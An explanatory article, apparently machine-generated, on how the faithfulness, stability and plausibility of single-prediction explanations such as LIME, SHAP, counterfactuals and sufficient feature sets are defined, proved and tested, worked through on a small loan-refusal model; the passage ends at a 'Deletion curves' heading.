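# Reliability of explanations of single model predictions and how it is measured

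## What it means for an explanation of one prediction to be reliable

An instance-level, or local, explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input, such as why it refused one loan application. A global explanation describes how a model behaves over all its inputs, but *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the reasons someone derives from it for a single output might not be accurate. Large models compute their outputs from millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read as reasons, so most instance-level explanations come from a separate program called an explainer.

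People want these explanations for different purposes. A clinician may want to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and a developer may want to know whether an error came from a feature that should not matter. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant its principal reasons, and regulators require those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender scored (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). Inaccurate reasons can lead an applicant to change things that did not affect the decision.

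"Reliable" can refer to at least four properties of an explanation: faithfulness to the model, stability, plausibility to a person, and truth about the input. An explanation can have any one of these without the other three.

### A loan model small enough to check

Take a bank whose model has three yes/no features: A (low income), B (missed payments) and C (short credit history). Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the model computes a refusal score:

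score = 0.1 + 0.2A + 0.5 max(B, C)

The term max(B, C) equals 1 if the applicant has missed payments, a short history or both. The bank refuses when the score is above 0.5. One applicant has all three risk factors, so their score is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.8, and the bank refuses.

A reader can understand a formula this short without an explainer. Because the reader can see what the model does, they can also check an explanation against it, which is hard to do with a large network.

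### How explainers arrive at their answers

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, computes these numbers by approximating the model near one input with a linear formula. *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, a comparison of popular explainers, describes how LIME makes altered copies of the input (5,000 by default), runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The formula's coefficients are the attributions.

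The size of the neighbourhood can change the explanation. In the loan model, A gets 0.2 in any neighbourhood, because low income always adds 0.2. If, after weighting, each feature independently keeps its "yes" in half of the copies, a plain least-squares fit gives B and C 0.25 each. In a tighter neighbourhood, where each feature keeps its "yes" in 80% of the copies, B and C get only 0.1 each, because a copy without B usually still has C. Low income then ranks first, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

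SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for splitting a payout among players. It starts from a reference input, here an applicant with none of the three marks and a score of 0.1. It then switches the features one at a time to the real applicant's values and records how much each switch changes the score. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it produces across all possible orders of switching.

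| Order of switching | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, A, C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Whichever of B and C comes first is credited with the whole 0.5, so on average they split it. The three values add up to 0.7, the distance from 0.1 to 0.8. With d features, an exact calculation needs 2^d runs of the model. For inputs with more than 11 features, the standard software therefore works from a sample, and its results can vary each time the calculation is repeated.

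Shapley values depend a good deal on the choice of reference. If the reference is instead an applicant with a low income and an otherwise clean record (score 0.3, approved), the Shapley value of low income falls from 0.2 to 0, while B and C keep their 0.25. Both results are correct, but they compare the applicant with different people. Sarpong and Commey (2026) generalise the point in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey whose central claim is that every attribution method makes assumptions, including one about what it means for a feature to be "absent". A program can fill in absent features without regard to the ones that are present, or with values that typically go with them. The two approaches are sure to agree only when the features are statistically independent.

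Gradient methods use slopes, which measure how fast the score changes as one feature changes slightly. They suit images and other inputs with continuous values. The slope at the input alone can miss a feature that matters. For example, if the loan features could take any value from 0 to 1, lowering B slightly would not change the score as long as C stayed at 1. Integrated Gradients, a widely used variant, adds up the slopes along a straight line from a reference to the input, so that the attributions sum to the difference in score between the two.

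A rationale names a subset of features as the important ones, without giving them numbers. Shanklin and colleagues note that one can read it as the claim that the output depends on those features, or as the claim that those features are enough to produce it. The rationale "missed payments" (B) is wrong on the first reading, because without B the score stays at 0.8 and the bank still refuses. It is right on the second, because B alone gives a score of 0.6, which is still a refusal.

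A concept bottleneck model has its explanation built in. Suppose the bank's model takes account statements as input. It first predicts a few human-named concepts from them (low income: yes; missed payments: yes; short history: yes) and then computes the score from those concepts alone. The list of predicted concepts is the explanation. A loan officer who spots a wrong entry can correct it and recompute the score, which researchers call an intervention. Such a model still needs checking. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that "inherently interpretable" is a claim about a model and has to be verified like any other.

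### The score or the decision

Low income (A) adds 0.2 to the applicant's score but has no bearing on the refusal. Removing it leaves the score at 0.6, still above the refusal threshold, and the bank would approve an applicant whose only mark was low income, with a score of 0.3. The bank refuses if B or C is present, so the Shapley values for the decision itself (1 for refusal, 0 for approval) are 0 for A and 0.5 each for B and C.

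So the statement "low income contributed 0.2" is faithful to the score but misleading about the refusal. An applicant who took it as advice and found a better-paid job would be refused again. One can judge whether an explanation is faithful only after specifying whether it explains the score or the refusal.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) make this argument in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, using a model with a starker mismatch. Its three features get Shapley values of 6, 6 and 10 on the score, but the feature with the value of 10 cannot affect the decision, because it raises the score only when another feature has already pushed the score past the threshold.

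Computing the attributions on the decision fixes this problem, but they still don't show which changes would reverse the decision. If a second bank refuses only applicants with both missed payments and a short history, the Shapley values of its decision for the same applicant are again 0, 0.5 and 0.5. But the applicant can get a loan from the second bank by fixing either problem, while the first bank requires fixing both. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also construct a case where removing one feature alone reverses the decision, yet that feature gets a weight of zero because its positive and negative effects in different orders cancel out.

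Their alternative is the counterfactual explanation, a set of features whose change would reverse the decision, with none that could be left out. The first bank's refusal has one such explanation, B and C together, while the second bank's has two, B alone and C alone. They tried the approach on 71,938 loans from the lending platform Lending Club, with a simulated rule that refused anyone whose estimated chance of default exceeded 23%. SHAP ranked the loan amount first for all four refusals they display. The counterfactuals were more informative about one of these, a $28,000 loan. An average-sized loan would have been approved, and so would the full amount if the applicant's income and credit history had both been average. Counterfactual explanations also depend on the value chosen to replace a changed feature, which here was the mean.

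Explaining the score is still reasonable. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons in refusal notices by Shapley values of the score, which avoids counting a joint effect twice. Shanklin and colleagues show the drawback with an invented applicant. A short history and high credit use add 4 to this applicant's score, but only in combination, while delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to short history and high credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Correcting either the short history or the high credit use would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either reason on the notice. If the credit-use entry was an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

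Ranking features by what happens when each one changes alone is no cure. On the loan model that rule gives B and C nothing.

### Four properties under one word

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does on a given input. Jacovi and Goldberg define it by the model's reasoning process, and Shanklin and colleagues by its behaviour. These definitions differ because two programs can make identical decisions by different computations, but a tester can usually observe only behaviour. For the loan applicant, "missed payments" and "short history" are both faithful reasons in the sense that either was enough for refusal. Suppose the bank has mixed up the applicant's file with a stranger's, and an explainer picks one of these two reasons at random on each run. Each answer is still faithful, even though the answers change between runs and are false of the applicant, who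 has borrowed for twenty years without missing a payment and does not believe them.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the explainer runs again, or when the input or the model changes in ways that should not matter. A stable explanation can still be wrong. For example, an explainer that gives "low income" as the reason for every loan refusal is perfectly stable. But if the model refuses a well-paid applicant because of missed payments, that explanation is unfaithful to the model's reasoning and false about the applicant's income.

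Real explainers show milder versions of this. *To trust or not to trust an explanation* reports 50 runs of SHAP and LIME on one person's data, for a model that predicted from personality traits whether someone was a frequent caffeine user. SHAP returned the same explanation every time, while LIME's choice of features varied. But SHAP scored 0.375 on local fidelity and LIME scored 0.762. Local fidelity measures how well the explainer's linear formula matches the model on altered copies of the input. LIME fits its formula to such copies, so the measure favours it, and SHAP's low score does not prove SHAP unfaithful. The score does show that getting the same explanation 50 times is little evidence of a good fit.

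An explanation can also be too stable. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) deals with groups of models that perform about equally well, called Rashomon sets. If a bank swaps one such model for another that makes similar predictions by a different mechanism, the explanation should change, because an unchanged explanation would hide the swap.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator that learns from explanations people have written, with no guarantee that its sentences reflect the model's computation. Attached to the loan model, it might produce "income too low for the amount requested" on one run and "too many recent credit applications" on the next, when neither is true of the applicant. A loan officer without the file would accept both. Jacovi and Goldberg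 think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, for instance when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the attached reasons for the model's own.

Measuring whether explanations help people perform better does not solve the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine an explainer that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would perform better with it because highlighted punctuation would reveal the model's errors, but none of the highlights would reflect what the model did. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

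An explanation is true of the input if its statements hold for the actual case. An explainer that copies a random line from the application form ("the applicant lives on the third floor") meets this criterion and no other. A true statement is more dangerous when it would also make a good reason for the prediction. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) observes that an explanation can be plausible and objectively correct but still unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion by another route. For example, the applicant does have a low income, which is a sensible reason to refuse a loan, but it played no part in this refusal. An explanation that is true of the input may also be wrong about causes in the world. The fact that missed payments raised the score does not establish that missed payments make people default, and Sarpong and Commey count confusing the two as a major source of misreading.

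"Reliability" has no fixed meaning, so figures for it from different papers may have little in common. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) uses the word for several kinds of stability. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, count an explanation as high-quality only if it is faithful, stable and plausible, but they do not require it to be true about the input.

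### Why an average does not vouch for one explanation

One explainer for the loan model removes one feature at a time and reports how far the score drops. It is exactly right for every applicant with at most one of B and C, and the drops add up to the whole score above the base of 0.1. If one applicant in twenty has both, the explainer is right 95% of the time, which would look excellent in a table of results. But for the applicant with all three marks, it reports 0.2 for low income and nothing for the other two, so the only reason it gives is the one that had no bearing on the refusal.

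Errors bunch up in real systems too. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon (2024), in *Selective Explanations*, studied fast explainers, which learn to guess in a single step the attributions that a slow, expensive method would produce. On census data with an income prediction task, the average squared error against the slow method was 0.014. On the half of cases that their check picked out as the better ones it was under 0.003. By arithmetic the other half averaged more than 0.025, at least eight times as bad. In one restaurant review that a model had classed as negative, the fast explainer missed the phrase "not amazing", which the slow one had picked up. (The slow method is itself only SHAP, so these errors measure distance from another explanation and not from the model.)

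The average may not carry over from one dataset to the next. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied the same faithfulness check to SHAP and LIME on two standard datasets. The violation rate was 6% for both methods on California house prices, but 26% for SHAP and 20% for LIME on wine quality.

Agreement between models' explanations is just as uneven. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five kinds of model on 24 datasets and compared their SHAP rankings on inputs where all five made the same prediction. The mean rank correlation was 0.57 (1 would be an identical ranking), with a standard deviation of 0.29, so the mean describes few individual cases well. Scoring each input by how far four of the models agreed helped predict whether the fifth model's explanation would match theirs. It matched 89.2% of the time when they agreed strongly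 and 34.1% when they agreed weakly. This is a single-author preprint, and agreement among models does not establish that an explanation is faithful to any one of them, but the results show that the mean omits useful information about individual inputs.

A confident prediction does not guarantee a reliable explanation either. Stradiotti and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence could separate good explanations from bad ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confidence scored 0.58 on a census income task and 0.24 on a sleep-monitoring task, where more confident predictions tended to have worse explanations. A checker trained to tell good explanations from bad scored 0.94 and 0.77. Some of that advantage is built in, since the checker received the same faithfulness and stability measurements that helped define a good explanation, and the human judgments were simulated.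 Confidence's low scores do not depend on the checker.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful everywhere, and suggest asking how faithful a method is for a particular region of inputs or for a single input. A developer with access to the model can reasonably ask this, but the loan applicant has only one decision and one list of reasons. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee, 2024) argues that in complex settings with many features, a recipient in this position may have no way to verify that the reasons are not made up.

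## What can be proved about a single explanation

A mathematical proof can sometimes show that a single explanation is reliable, which an average over many cases cannot do. Researchers have proved guarantees, for instance that the features in a particular rationale are enough to determine the model's output. They have also proved limits on what anyone can conclude from an explanation, even one computed without error.

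### What an attribution cannot reveal

An applicant who learns that income added 0.2 to their refusal score will probably want to know whether earning more would lower it. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of explainers, the applicant cannot tell this from the attribution alone.

The theorem covers explainers that are both complete and linear. An explainer is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the reference inputs:

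sum of attributions = f(x) − average of f over the reference

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both linear.

The theorem also requires that the feature vary over a range and that some reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The models under consideration must be varied enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks meet this requirement, but the loan model, with its three yes/no features, is too simple.

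Suppose a bank's refusal score depends only on income. The applicant's score is 0.6 and the average score over the reference applicants is 0.4. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its attribution to be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, whether the score rises or falls with income near the applicant's level. If the bank changed how it scores people with very different incomes, so that the average rose to 0.8, the attribution would become −0.2, even though nothing had changed for anyone near the applicant. Linearity extends the argument to inputs with many features, because income must get the same attribution as before when the model ignores all the others.

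Bilodeau and colleagues proved more generally that, for any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, some model in the class has both. They then considered a user who applies a rule to the attribution to decide, say, whether raising a feature would raise the output. The rule's worst-case accuracy on models where the answer is yes and its worst-case accuracy on models where the answer is no add up to at most 1, the total a coin flip achieves.

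A positive attribution therefore does not imply that increasing the feature increases the output, and a zero attribution does not imply that the output is independent of the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 *Nature* study of cancer trials that drew the second conclusion, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

This theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't show how often the problem arises in real models. It never arises in a linear model. For a family of simple polynomials with one random coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the direction of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and moved single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close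 to chance in almost every test of predicting whether the output would rise, or whether it would change at all. Plain slopes and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. Every method was close to chance on images, though predicting the effect of a single pixel is a harsh test.

Their way out is to state the question precisely and then run the model to answer it. To find out whether a model ignores a feature, a tester can set the feature to random values within the range of interest and watch for a change. Suppose the output cannot change faster than some known rate L. Then n runs never raise a false alarm, and they detect a change of size ε within a distance δ with probability at least

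1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With L = 1, a 1% change in output and a 5% change in the feature, five runs give a 92% chance of detection. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features. The method also requires a value for L, which is often impractical to compute for a large network.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features cannot represent even some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributing predictions to groups of features instead.

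Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are collinear (so closely correlated that one can stand in for another), no ranking of features by importance can match the model, stay the same after retraining and order every pair. Retraining can produce two equally good models that rely on such a pair in opposite orders, so any fixed order is wrong for one of them. They checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics, and recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. The theorem concerns a feature's importance over a whole dataset, so it does not directly limit explanations of one prediction.

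### Sets of features that guarantee the output

An explainer can look for features that guarantee the output instead of dividing credit among features. A set of features is sufficient if the model gives the same output whenever those features keep their values, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it makes it insufficient. For the loan refusal, the minimal sufficient sets are {B} (missed payments) and {C} (short history).

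Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Low income (A) is irrelevant to the refusal because the minimal sufficient sets are {B} and {C}. An irrelevant feature also never appears in a minimal counterfactual explanation, because the two kinds of set determine each other. A minimal counterfactual has to change at least one feature in every minimal sufficient set, and nothing beyond that, so here it changes B and C.

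Huang and Marques-Silva's complaint is that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. A model with two yes/no features, which Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, use as an example, is small enough to check by hand:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

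For the input in the top row, feature 1 alone guarantees the output of 1, so feature 2 is irrelevant. The Shapley calculation starts from the average output over all four rows, 0.75. Fixing feature 1 first raises the average to 1, a change of 0.25. Fixing feature 2 first raises it to 1.25, and then fixing feature 1 lowers it to 1, a change of −0.25. Feature 1's two changes average to 0, so its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2 changes the average by 0.5 when it is fixed first and by 0 when it is fixed second, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

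Huang and Marques-Silva proved that such functions exist for any number of features above two or three, depending on the kind of failure. In one of their examples, the output is 1 only when feature 4 is present together with exactly two of features 1, 2 and 3. When all four are present, the output is 0, and features 1 to 3 guarantee this whether or not feature 4 is present. Yet feature 4 has the Shapley value with the largest magnitude, about 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the others.

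Some of these failures are common among small functions. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) checked every non-constant yes/no function of four features. For more than 99% of them, an irrelevant feature can have a non-zero Shapley value, and for more than half, an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. An irrelevant feature ranks first in only 1.9%.

One objection is that toy functions prove little about real models. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) anticipates this and answers that exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for complex classifiers, so nobody can run the same check on them. The group has since built counterexamples with continuous inputs and outputs, including some whose output can change only at a limited rate. These show that the problem does not come from yes/no features, but they are hand-built and do not show how often trained models behave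 this way.

In a 2025 paper quoted by Létoffé and colleagues, Zezhen Dawn He and Yaron Shaposhnik defend SHAP by pointing to discoveries made with it and to more than 34,000 citations of the original work. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity cannot establish rigour, and they are right that citations do not refute a counterexample.

A better defence is that the Shapley values in the table correctly measure how learning each feature's value shifts the expected output, starting from no knowledge of the input. Learning that feature 2 is 1 does shift that expectation, because feature 2 matters a great deal when feature 1 is 0. The mistake is to read the values as explaining what determined this particular output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), which came from outside the group, had already taken a similar view and advised against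 Shapley values except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

The critics have also softened their position. In 2023 they called the whole concept of Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed, but *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the problem to the characteristic function, the rule that assigns a worth to each set of features before the Shapley formula divides it up. SHAP uses the average output with those features fixed. The paper proposes a replacement that gives a set a worth of 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it is not, so a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

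For the loan refusal, the corrected values match the Shapley values of the decision, so they are also the same for the second bank, which refuses only when B and C are both present. But the two banks have different sufficient sets, since the second bank has only one, {B, C}.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on eleven datasets, measuring how well their top five features agreed on a scale from 0 to 1. Mean agreement ranged from 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers to 0.0 on images of handwritten digits. The researchers describe this as essentially no correlation, which is too strong for the iris result. Low agreement alone does not prove SHAP wrong, because the two tools compute different quantities.

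### What a guarantee costs

The basic procedure for finding one minimal sufficient set starts with all the features fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, it checks whether any combination of values for the released features could change the output. If so, it fixes the feature it just released again. In the loan model, releasing A cannot change the output, and neither can releasing B while C stays fixed. Releasing C as well would allow an approval, so C stays fixed and the answer is {C}. Trying C before B gives {B}. Both answers come with a proof, but two applicants with identical files could receive different reasons if the features are released in a different order.

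The check takes the most computation because it covers every possible combination of values. Efficient algorithms exist for some families of models, including naive Bayes, linear and monotonic classifiers (in a monotonic classifier, raising a feature can push the output in only one direction). For others, such as random forests, finding even one set is computationally hard, and researchers translate the model into logical formulas and run a solver on them.

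Listing every minimal sufficient set can be impractical even when finding one is easy. If a bank refuses anyone with at least 10 of 20 risk factors, an applicant with all 20 has 184,756 such sets, one for every choice of 10 factors.

For complex models, the group's own tool tests sufficiency only on a sample of inputs, such as the training data. This makes the check fast, but the check then guarantees only that no input in the sample contradicts the explanation, and an input outside the sample might.

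### Certifying a rationale by sampling

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, require less than sufficiency and can therefore give guarantees for large networks. Their method starts from a rationale, usually the top quarter of the features in an attribution. It blanks out the other features and tests whether the prediction stays the same when a few of them are restored.

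In one example, LIME selects patches of a photograph that are enough on their own for an image model to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle. Adding three more patches from the same photograph changes the prediction to "coral reef".

A rationale is hard stable at radius r if the prediction stays the same for every way of adding r or fewer features to it. The stability rate at radius r is the share of those ways, including adding nothing, that leave the prediction unchanged. Jin and colleagues call this graded version soft stability. Stability here refers to whether the prediction stays the same when features are added to a fixed explanation, whereas the term usually refers to whether the explanation itself changes.

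In the loan model, blanking out a feature means setting it to "no". Missed payments alone lead to a refusal, and adding other features never changes that, so {B} has a stability rate of 1 at every radius. Low income alone leads to an approval. At radius 1, the possible sets are {A}, {A, B} and {A, C}, and only {A} leads to an approval, so the stability rate of {A} is 1/3. Radius 2 adds {A, B, C}, which leads to a refusal, so the rate falls to 1/4.

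With hundreds of features there are far too many combinations to try, so the stability certification algorithm samples them:

1. Choose a radius r, an acceptable error ε and an acceptable chance of failure δ. These determine the number of samples N.
2. Draw a number k between 0 and r, giving each k a weight equal to the number of ways to choose k features from outside the rationale. For {A} at radius 2, the numbers 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.
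3. Pick k of those features at random, show them to the model together with the rationale, and blank out everything else.
4. Record whether the prediction matches the one for the rationale alone.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are N results. The share of matches is the estimated stability rate.

To be within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm needs

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

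With ε and δ both 0.1, this is 149.8, so 150 samples are enough. The hard version needs fewer, because it only has to rule out a high failure rate:

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

This comes to 21.9, or 22 samples. If more than 10% of the combinations changed the prediction, the chance that 22 samples would all miss them would be below 0.9²², which is just under 10%. Neither formula contains the number of features, so a large image needs no more samples than a short sentence. Greater precision requires more samples, and cutting ε to 0.01 raises the two sample counts to 14,979 and 230.

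The name "hard" is too strong here. Jin and colleagues divide each image into 196 patches and keep 49 of them as the rationale, which leaves 147 to add. At radius 2 there are 10,879 combinations. After 22 matches out of 22, more than a thousand of these could still change the prediction without contradicting the certificate. Nearly 99% of the combinations add exactly two patches, so the sample contains almost no cases where only one is added. It would help to measure the rate separately for each number of added features and report the lowest, an alternative that Jin and colleagues mention.

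The earlier approach, from *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023), does cover every combination. It replaces the model with a smoothed version that averages the predictions for many copies of the input, each copy keeping any given feature with probability λ. The smoothed model can react only weakly to any one feature, which gives a certified radius of

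(top class probability − runner-up probability) / 2λ

If the two probabilities are 0.8 and 0.1 and λ is 0.25, the formula gives a radius of 1.4, so adding any one feature is certain not to change the prediction. At this λ, the radius cannot exceed two, even for a perfectly confident model. A smaller λ increases the radius, but the model then receives less of each input and becomes less accurate. The guarantee also applies to the smoothed model, which may not be the one that made the decision. Sampling works on the original model, but its guarantee is only statistical.

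Jin and colleagues compared the two approaches on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,653 tweets, using 150 samples for each sampling certificate. Sampling usually certified more, except on the language model, RoBERTa, where heavy smoothing was competitive at small radii. Sampling also gave informative results at radii too large for the smoothing certificates. On the image models, rationales from LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than those from gradient methods, and all of them beat a random choice of patches. On RoBERTa, the methods were harder to tell apart.

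Mild smoothing, in which the model kept each feature at least half the time, generally improved stability and lowered accuracy only slightly. Jin and colleagues also proved that smoothing improves a lower bound on the stability rate, shrinking the bound's distance from 1 by a factor of λ. This does not guarantee a better rate for every rationale, since the true rate may already have been well above the bound.

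A high stability rate does not show that a rationale identifies the features behind the model's prediction. In the loan model, {A, B} scores 1 at every radius, just as {B} does, although low income does not affect the refusal. A stable rationale may not even lead to the model's original decision. Suppose a third bank refuses only applicants with all three risk factors. It refuses an applicant who has all three, but {A} is hard stable at radius 1 for that applicant because A alone, A with B, and A with C all lead to approval.

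The result also depends on how features are "blanked out", as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. If the tester filled in missing features from a typical applicant with a short credit history, low income "alone" would include a short history. The first bank would then refuse in every combination, and the stability rate of {A} at radius 2 would rise from 1/4 to 1. The problem is more basic for images, because a photograph with three quarters of its patches missing may be unlike anything in the model's training data. The certificate describes how the model treats such inputs, but the model may have treated the original photograph differently.

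## Testing faithfulness by changing the input

Few explanations come with a proof that they are faithful, so most tests of faithfulness are experiments on the model. The tester removes or alters the features that an explanation presents as important, runs the model again and records how much the prediction's score changes. A large drop is evidence that the explanation is faithful. Other tests keep those features, remove everything else and check that the score stays about the same. Neither kind of test requires access to the model's internals.

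In text, a tester can delete words. Most other inputs must have a value for every feature, so the tester "removes" a feature by replacing its value with a baseline, such as grey for a pixel or "no" for a risk factor on a loan file.

### Removing the rationale, or keeping nothing else

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two measures for rationales. If s(x) is the score of the full input x and R is the rationale, then:

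comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good, because the model should lose confidence without the features it relied on. Low sufficiency is good, despite the name, because the number measures what the model loses when it receives only the rationale. For the loan applicant with low income (A), missed payments (B) and a short credit history (C), whose score is 0.8, the values are:

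| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| {B} | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |
| {A, B} | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 |
| {B, C} | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 |

Of the two single-feature rationales, {A} does better on comprehensiveness and {B} does better on sufficiency. Comprehensiveness therefore ranks low income, which had no bearing on the refusal, above a feature that was enough by itself to cause refusal.

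The problem arises partly because both measures use the score. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) uses a variant that counts changed predictions instead. Under this variant, {A} loses its advantage because removing either feature doesn't change the refusal.

Adding a feature to a rationale never worsens either measure on the loan model, so a comparison is fair only between rationales of equal length. DeYoung and colleagues turn an attribution into a rationale by taking its top-ranked words, up to the average number that people marked in that dataset. They also average each measure over rationales made from the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

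The results depend on the model as well as the explanation, so they should be compared with a baseline. On movie reviews, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.187 and its sufficiency 0.093, against 0.058 and 0.330 for a random ranking of words. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about long passages, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.028 and the random ranking's was 0. The BoolQ model performed poorly, and DeYoung and colleagues observe that differences between explanations tend to be marginal when the model is weak.

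### Testing the numbers in an attribution

An attribution also gives amounts, and a tester can treat these as forecasts of how far the score will drop. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined infidelity as the average squared error of such forecasts:

infidelity = average of [φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I))]²

Here φ is the list of attributions and I is the change subtracted from the input, drawn from a set the tester chooses. When the features are yes/no and the change deletes some of them, φ·I is the sum of the deleted features' attributions. Lower scores are better.

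For the loan applicant, the Shapley values are (0.2, 0.25, 0.25), and removing one feature at a time gives the attributions (0.2, 0, 0).

| Deleted | Actual drop | Shapley forecast | Squared error | Forecast of (0.2, 0, 0) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0 |
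| A, C | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B, C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, B, C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

If the tester deletes one feature at a time, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0.042 and (0.2, 0, 0) has 0, the best possible score. If the tester deletes only B and C together, the Shapley values have an infidelity of 0 and (0.2, 0, 0) has 0.25. Over the first six rows, both have an infidelity of 0.042. A third attribution, (0.1, 0.15, 0.15), has a lower infidelity over those rows, 0.017, although it gives low income only half of what low income always adds.

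Yeh and colleagues proved that this dependence is general. The set of changes largely determines which attribution has the lowest infidelity. When the tester deletes single features, it is the attribution that single deletions produce. When the tester weights the deletions as the Shapley formula does, it is the Shapley values. (With three features, that weighting treats the six partial deletions equally and requires an exact match when all three are deleted, which breaks the tie.) For tiny changes to one feature at a time, it is the slope.

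Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, used a correlation instead of an error. The tester fixes a number of features to delete, tries different sets S of that size, and compares forecasts with results:

faithfulness correlation = corr(sum of attributions in S, s(x) − s(x without S))

Scores range from −1 (worst) to 1 (best). For single features, the loan applicant's Shapley values score −1 and (0.2, 0, 0) scores 1. For pairs, the two scores are reversed. The scores are this extreme because B and C are interchangeable, so each comparison has only two distinct points. Larger models can show milder versions of the same reversal.

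Correlation also doesn't depend on the scale of the attributions. Multiplying every attribution by ten would leave it unchanged but would usually make infidelity much worse. When there are many features, there are too many sets of them to try, so a tester samples the sets. Bhatt and colleagues warn that the resulting estimate may be inaccurate.

### Deletion curves

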